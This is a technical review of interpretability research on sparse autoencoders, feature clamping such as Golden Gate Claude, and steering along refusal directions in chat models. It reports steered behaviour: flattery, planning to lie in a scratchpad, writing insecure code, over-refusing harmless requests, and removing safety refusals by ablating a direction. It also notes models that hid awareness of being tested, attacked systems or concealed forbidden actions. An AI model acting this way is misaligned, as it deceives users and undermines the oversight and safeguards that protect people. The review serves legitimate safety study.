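Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept, they ran a short prompt ending in its name and took the five most active features. The model wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any of the features was specific to the concept.

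How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it gets a feature. The team measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts each. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features for the same chance.

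A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still capture the concept through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But anyone searching the dictionary for a rare and dangerous concept could fail to find it, even though the model represents it.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which is known as feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. The number of features depends partly on the size of the SAE, so it is hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of concepts the model uses.

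The paper's limitations section goes further. The authors thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Claude itself. They considered that unworkable without more efficient algorithms. Other problems would remain even with unlimited compute:

- Without a direct measure of interpretability, there is no principled way to trade reconstruction against sparsity.
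- A model may spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream adds up what earlier layers have written, but a feature that later layers complete will still look incomplete halfway through.
- Attention heads may have their own form of superposition, which these SAEs do not untangle.
- Researchers have done little to test the theory of features and superposition. Some concepts may take the form of curved, higher-dimensional shapes instead of single directions.

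The authors also believed that shrinkage was significantly harming their SAEs. They had tried a different penalty to reduce it, which improved the usual scores but made the features less interpretable, and they did not know why. This is a reason for caution about all work that judges SAEs by those scores, including the benchmarks for Gated SAEs.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* removed the L1 penalty. Its encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. If the values are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and k is 2, the result is 3, 1.2, 0 and 0. The loss is just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the values, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many active features as a complicated one. In tests on GPT-2 small, TopK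 clearly beat the standard design and reconstructed activations about as well as Gated SAEs.

The team trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, so the dictionary had about 15 million live ones, more than an Anthropic dictionary twice the size. The team credited this to starting each feature's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, and to adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had not. Without such measures, as many as 90% of the features died.

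The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but the team considered this misleading because the measure's baseline, zeroing the residual stream, raises the loss so much. They instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE's reconstruction in place. The result was 10% of GPT-4's training compute, which gives a much better idea of what the SAE fails to capture.

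They also measured the quality of the features in three ways, mostly on GPT-2 small:

- Whether the dictionary contained features that people would expect to find. The team used 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a text, and checked how well the best single feature did on each.
- Whether a simple pattern of words could predict when a feature was active. The test penalised explanations that were too broad. An earlier scoring method had given a high mark to "stop" as the explanation of a feature that responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".
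- Whether ablating a feature affected only a few of the possible next tokens. Ablating a feature had an effective reach of 10–14% of them, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three measures. Allowing more active features made the word patterns worse predictors but improved the other two measures, up to a point, so no single value of k is best for all three. Reconstruction alone can't settle the choice either, because an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly with one feature each and explain nothing. The team also reported that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things when the team looked at random activations instead of the strongest.

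### How SAEs have fared since

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had shown that a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a standard encoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves its input unchanged above it. In July 2024 the same Google DeepMind team simplified the design by dropping the separate gate and training the thresholds directly, with a penalty on L0 itself.

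Better reconstruction did not make SAEs the best tool for practical tasks. In March 2025 the team published a progress update, "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research" (listed among its outputs in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers that used SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in conditions that might favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled training data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

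These results matter because a good dictionary should make such tasks easier, but they cover cases where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues had argued that a dictionary is most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, which comparing classifiers does not test.

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

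Other critics doubt the evidence that SAE features mean anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites work showing that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence on its own, and researchers need to compare their results with those from an untrained network. Experiments in which changing a feature has the expected effect, as with the code errors, are harder to dismiss this way.

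A more radical objection is that models may not need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole seems to mean the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.) He argues that most apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits of true neurons can be nearly as small as circuits of features, but it contradicts neurons' low scores in both of Anthropic's studies. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as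 one job.

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs alongside newer methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the two train together. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not said so. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant.

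In December 2026 the company's interpretability team announced that full explanation was no longer its first priority. The team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. It also uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehave, after cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

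## Steering a model along one direction: Golden Gate Claude and refusal

Researchers named the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries based on the text that activated them, which doesn't show whether the features affect what the model writes. Steering tests this by changing activations while the model runs. SHIFT does so by switching features off, and researchers can also turn them up.

It is easy to confuse three claims about a direction in a model's activation space:

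- **It responds to a concept.** The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on text about the bridge.
- **Changing it changes behaviour.** When researchers turn the feature up, the model writes about the bridge.
- **The model normally uses it that way.** When the model mentions the bridge in ordinary use, it does so partly because this feature is active.

Normal use is the hardest of these to establish, because steering can push activations into states that they would never reach on their own.

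### Clamping a feature

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by clamping, which means holding one SAE feature at a chosen value. They split the activation at the model's middle layer into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, changed the strength of one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back. If the feature has direction d and strength f on some token, clamping it to c turns the activation x into

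x′ = x + (c − f)d.

The later layers then run as usual. The team did this at every token and gave c as a multiple of the feature's maximum strength on the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 4, clamping the feature to 10 times the maximum sets it to 40. This adds 40d where the feature is off and 36d where it is already at 4. A negative c, which the encoder could never produce, pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

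Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's normal range. The team suspected that a concept normally activates several related features together, so one feature alone has to be unusually strong. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's normal maximum. At about 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

When the team set the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects Claude's output, because the team had named the feature from texts where it was active and then tested it on a prompt where it was not. However, it is weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use, since the activation was far higher than any in the training data.

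Clamping the code error feature to 3 times its maximum produced the false error message for correct code. When the team clamped it to −5 times its maximum, Claude read a program with a misspelt variable and gave the answer that the program would have produced without the mistake. After a small change to the end of the prompt, Claude rewrote the function correctly, although this result was sensitive to the prompt's details.

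The feature is normally active on such mistakes, so the missing error message suggests that Claude uses it to detect them. But setting the feature to −5 times its maximum does more than remove it. Setting a feature to zero, as the team did in the Kobe Bryant example, is a better test of whether the model normally uses it.

In another experiment, the team clamped the addition feature to 5 times its maximum and asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

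Clamping could also correct a false statement. The team asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten it. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

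This result comes from one prompt, and it doesn't show that the internal conflict feature detects lies. The feature was already active when Claude gave its usual false answer, and strengthening it made Claude give the true one.

### The public demonstration

On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours, with the bridge feature turned up. Visitors to the Claude website could switch to it by clicking a bridge logo. According to Anthropic, the model would suggest spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

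The software blogger Simon Willison (2024) asked Golden Gate Claude to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the ingredients included a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to let the fog roll in. A notice on the screen warned users not to expect reasonable answers.

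Anthropic called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge and that it had not retrained the model on new examples. The company said that being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

The change affected only one feature, but it had broad effects on the model's answers. The bridge turned up in answers to most questions, and the pretzel recipe was useless. Anyone who tried the model could see the feature's effect, which is a real result for a commercial model. However, the demonstration added little evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

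### Features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to ways an AI system might cause harm. They found features for secrecy, flattery, insecure code, hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment, and treacherous turns, in which someone reveals their true aims after gaining an advantage.

Several of these changed Claude's behaviour when clamped to 5 times their maximum:

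- With the feature for sycophantic praise, Claude called a user "an unmatched genius" for supposedly inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Normally, it pointed out that the saying was old.
- With the secrecy feature, Claude planned to lie to the user while reasoning in a scratchpad.
- With the unsafe code feature, it wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. The program it wrote normally did not have this flaw.

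The authors warned against reading these results as evidence of hidden intentions, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They did not find it surprising that the model has features for betrayal and killer robots, since it was trained on a huge amount of human writing that includes many stories about both. Forcing a feature far above its normal range also gives little evidence of how often the model would behave that way without steering.

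In another experiment, the team asked Claude questions about itself, such as how it felt, and looked for features that were active on these but not on a question about the weather. These included features for ghosts, being trapped, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team pointed out that Claude might use a feature for emotions to say that it has none, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless, though a more sinister reading is also possible.

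The authors also said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety. They thought the more important question was when the features become active, for example during attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

### The refusal direction

A researcher who already has a behaviour in mind does not need a dictionary to find a direction for it. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Take French and English text in a model with two-dimensional activations, where the first number is higher for French and the second depends on the topic:

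| | First text | Second text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 1) | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| English | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

The difference between the averages is (3, 0), which lies entirely along the language axis because the topics cancel out. Adding it to the first English activation gives (4, 3), which matches the French average on the language axis and keeps the original topic. Using only the first text in each language would have given a difference of (2, −2), which reflects topic as much as language.

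Arditi and colleagues used this method to study refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, measured between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They did this at many places in the model and chose the direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

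Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, which showed how fragile the safety training of open models was.

This is better evidence than Golden Gate Claude that models normally use the direction being changed. The team added the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests without rescaling it, so a harmless request moved about as far as the typical gap between the two. Removing the direction also changed how the models responded to requests they would ordinarily have refused, so they seem to depend on it when they refuse.

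The label "refusal direction" is an interpretation. The two sets of prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse, so the average difference could reflect either. Gemma refused a harmless request about yoga and gave danger as its reason, so adding the direction may have changed how the model judged the request, not only whether it refused.

### Is there only one?

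Later work has tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that directions related to harmfulness may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message. If so, a model could detect that a request is harmful before it determines its response, and measuring one direction just before the answer would miss that earlier step.

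Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that only one direction controls refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradients to search for directions that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all sums of a few basis directions with weights that are zero or positive. With two basis directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and every direction in it affects refusal.

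As the team added dimensions to the cones, more of the directions sampled from them had little effect. Among the Qwen models, this happened faster in the smaller ones. The authors suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more separate directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Several directions could still be different ways of reaching one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix them together. In one test, removing either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. The team therefore looked for pairs where removing one direction left the other's presence almost unchanged at every layer, and found several directions that met this condition.

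This is strong evidence against a unique refusal direction, but weaker evidence that the model has several separate reasons to refuse. The team trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which it had produced with the original difference-in-means direction. The authors accept that this may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. Finding that a direction can control refusal also doesn't show how much it contributes when a model refuses an ordinary request.

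In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks the model cannot do and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or inability.

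Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the model refused more harmful requests and mistakenly refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy, asked for more details or politely deflected the question. SAE features gave a possible explanation, because a core of them was shared across many kinds of refusal and a larger number were specific to certain kinds.

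Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. Refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories for missing information or abilities. The 2024 finding that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off therefore holds up for the kinds of request that Arditi and colleagues tested, but "a single direction" is too simple a description of how models represent refusal in general.

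### SAE features against simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues had also tried difference-in-means, and it mostly failed. For each of seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked, they built a direction from the examples that could be used to find the feature, typically only one or two. Only two of the directions, for gender bias and agreement, steered Claude as well as the feature did. The other five, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, produced no useful changes at any strength the team tried.

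This need not conflict with the success of Arditi and colleagues. A direction computed from one or two examples also captures other differences between the prompts, such as the topic in the French example. If the examples are independent, averaging over 128 of them makes this noise about 11 times smaller than with one. Arditi and colleagues also chose the best of many candidate directions, while Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used only the middle layer. The Anthropic comparison favoured SAEs because it included only cases where a feature had already worked. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that with more examples, other methods might match or beat features.

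In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on the open Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples for each concept. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model then graded the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept and neglecting the task, as Golden Gate Claude did with its pretzel recipe.

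Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for steering with difference-in-means and 0.165 for steering with SAE features. SAE features therefore gave no advantage over plain averages when examples were available. Wu and colleagues partly blamed poor labels, since steering with a mislabeled feature adds the wrong concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this explanation. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the clamping strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

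On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the concept appeared.

They claim in their title that SAEs can beat simple baselines, but their comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts and the SAE score came from new ones. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The new features were also a small selection that matched their labels unusually well, so the results show SAE steering at its best.

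The more convincing result is that features chosen only because they were active on a topic usually also made the model write about that topic. The selection included a test of how strongly each feature affected the model's output, but leaving that test out made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what features mean than for running a product.
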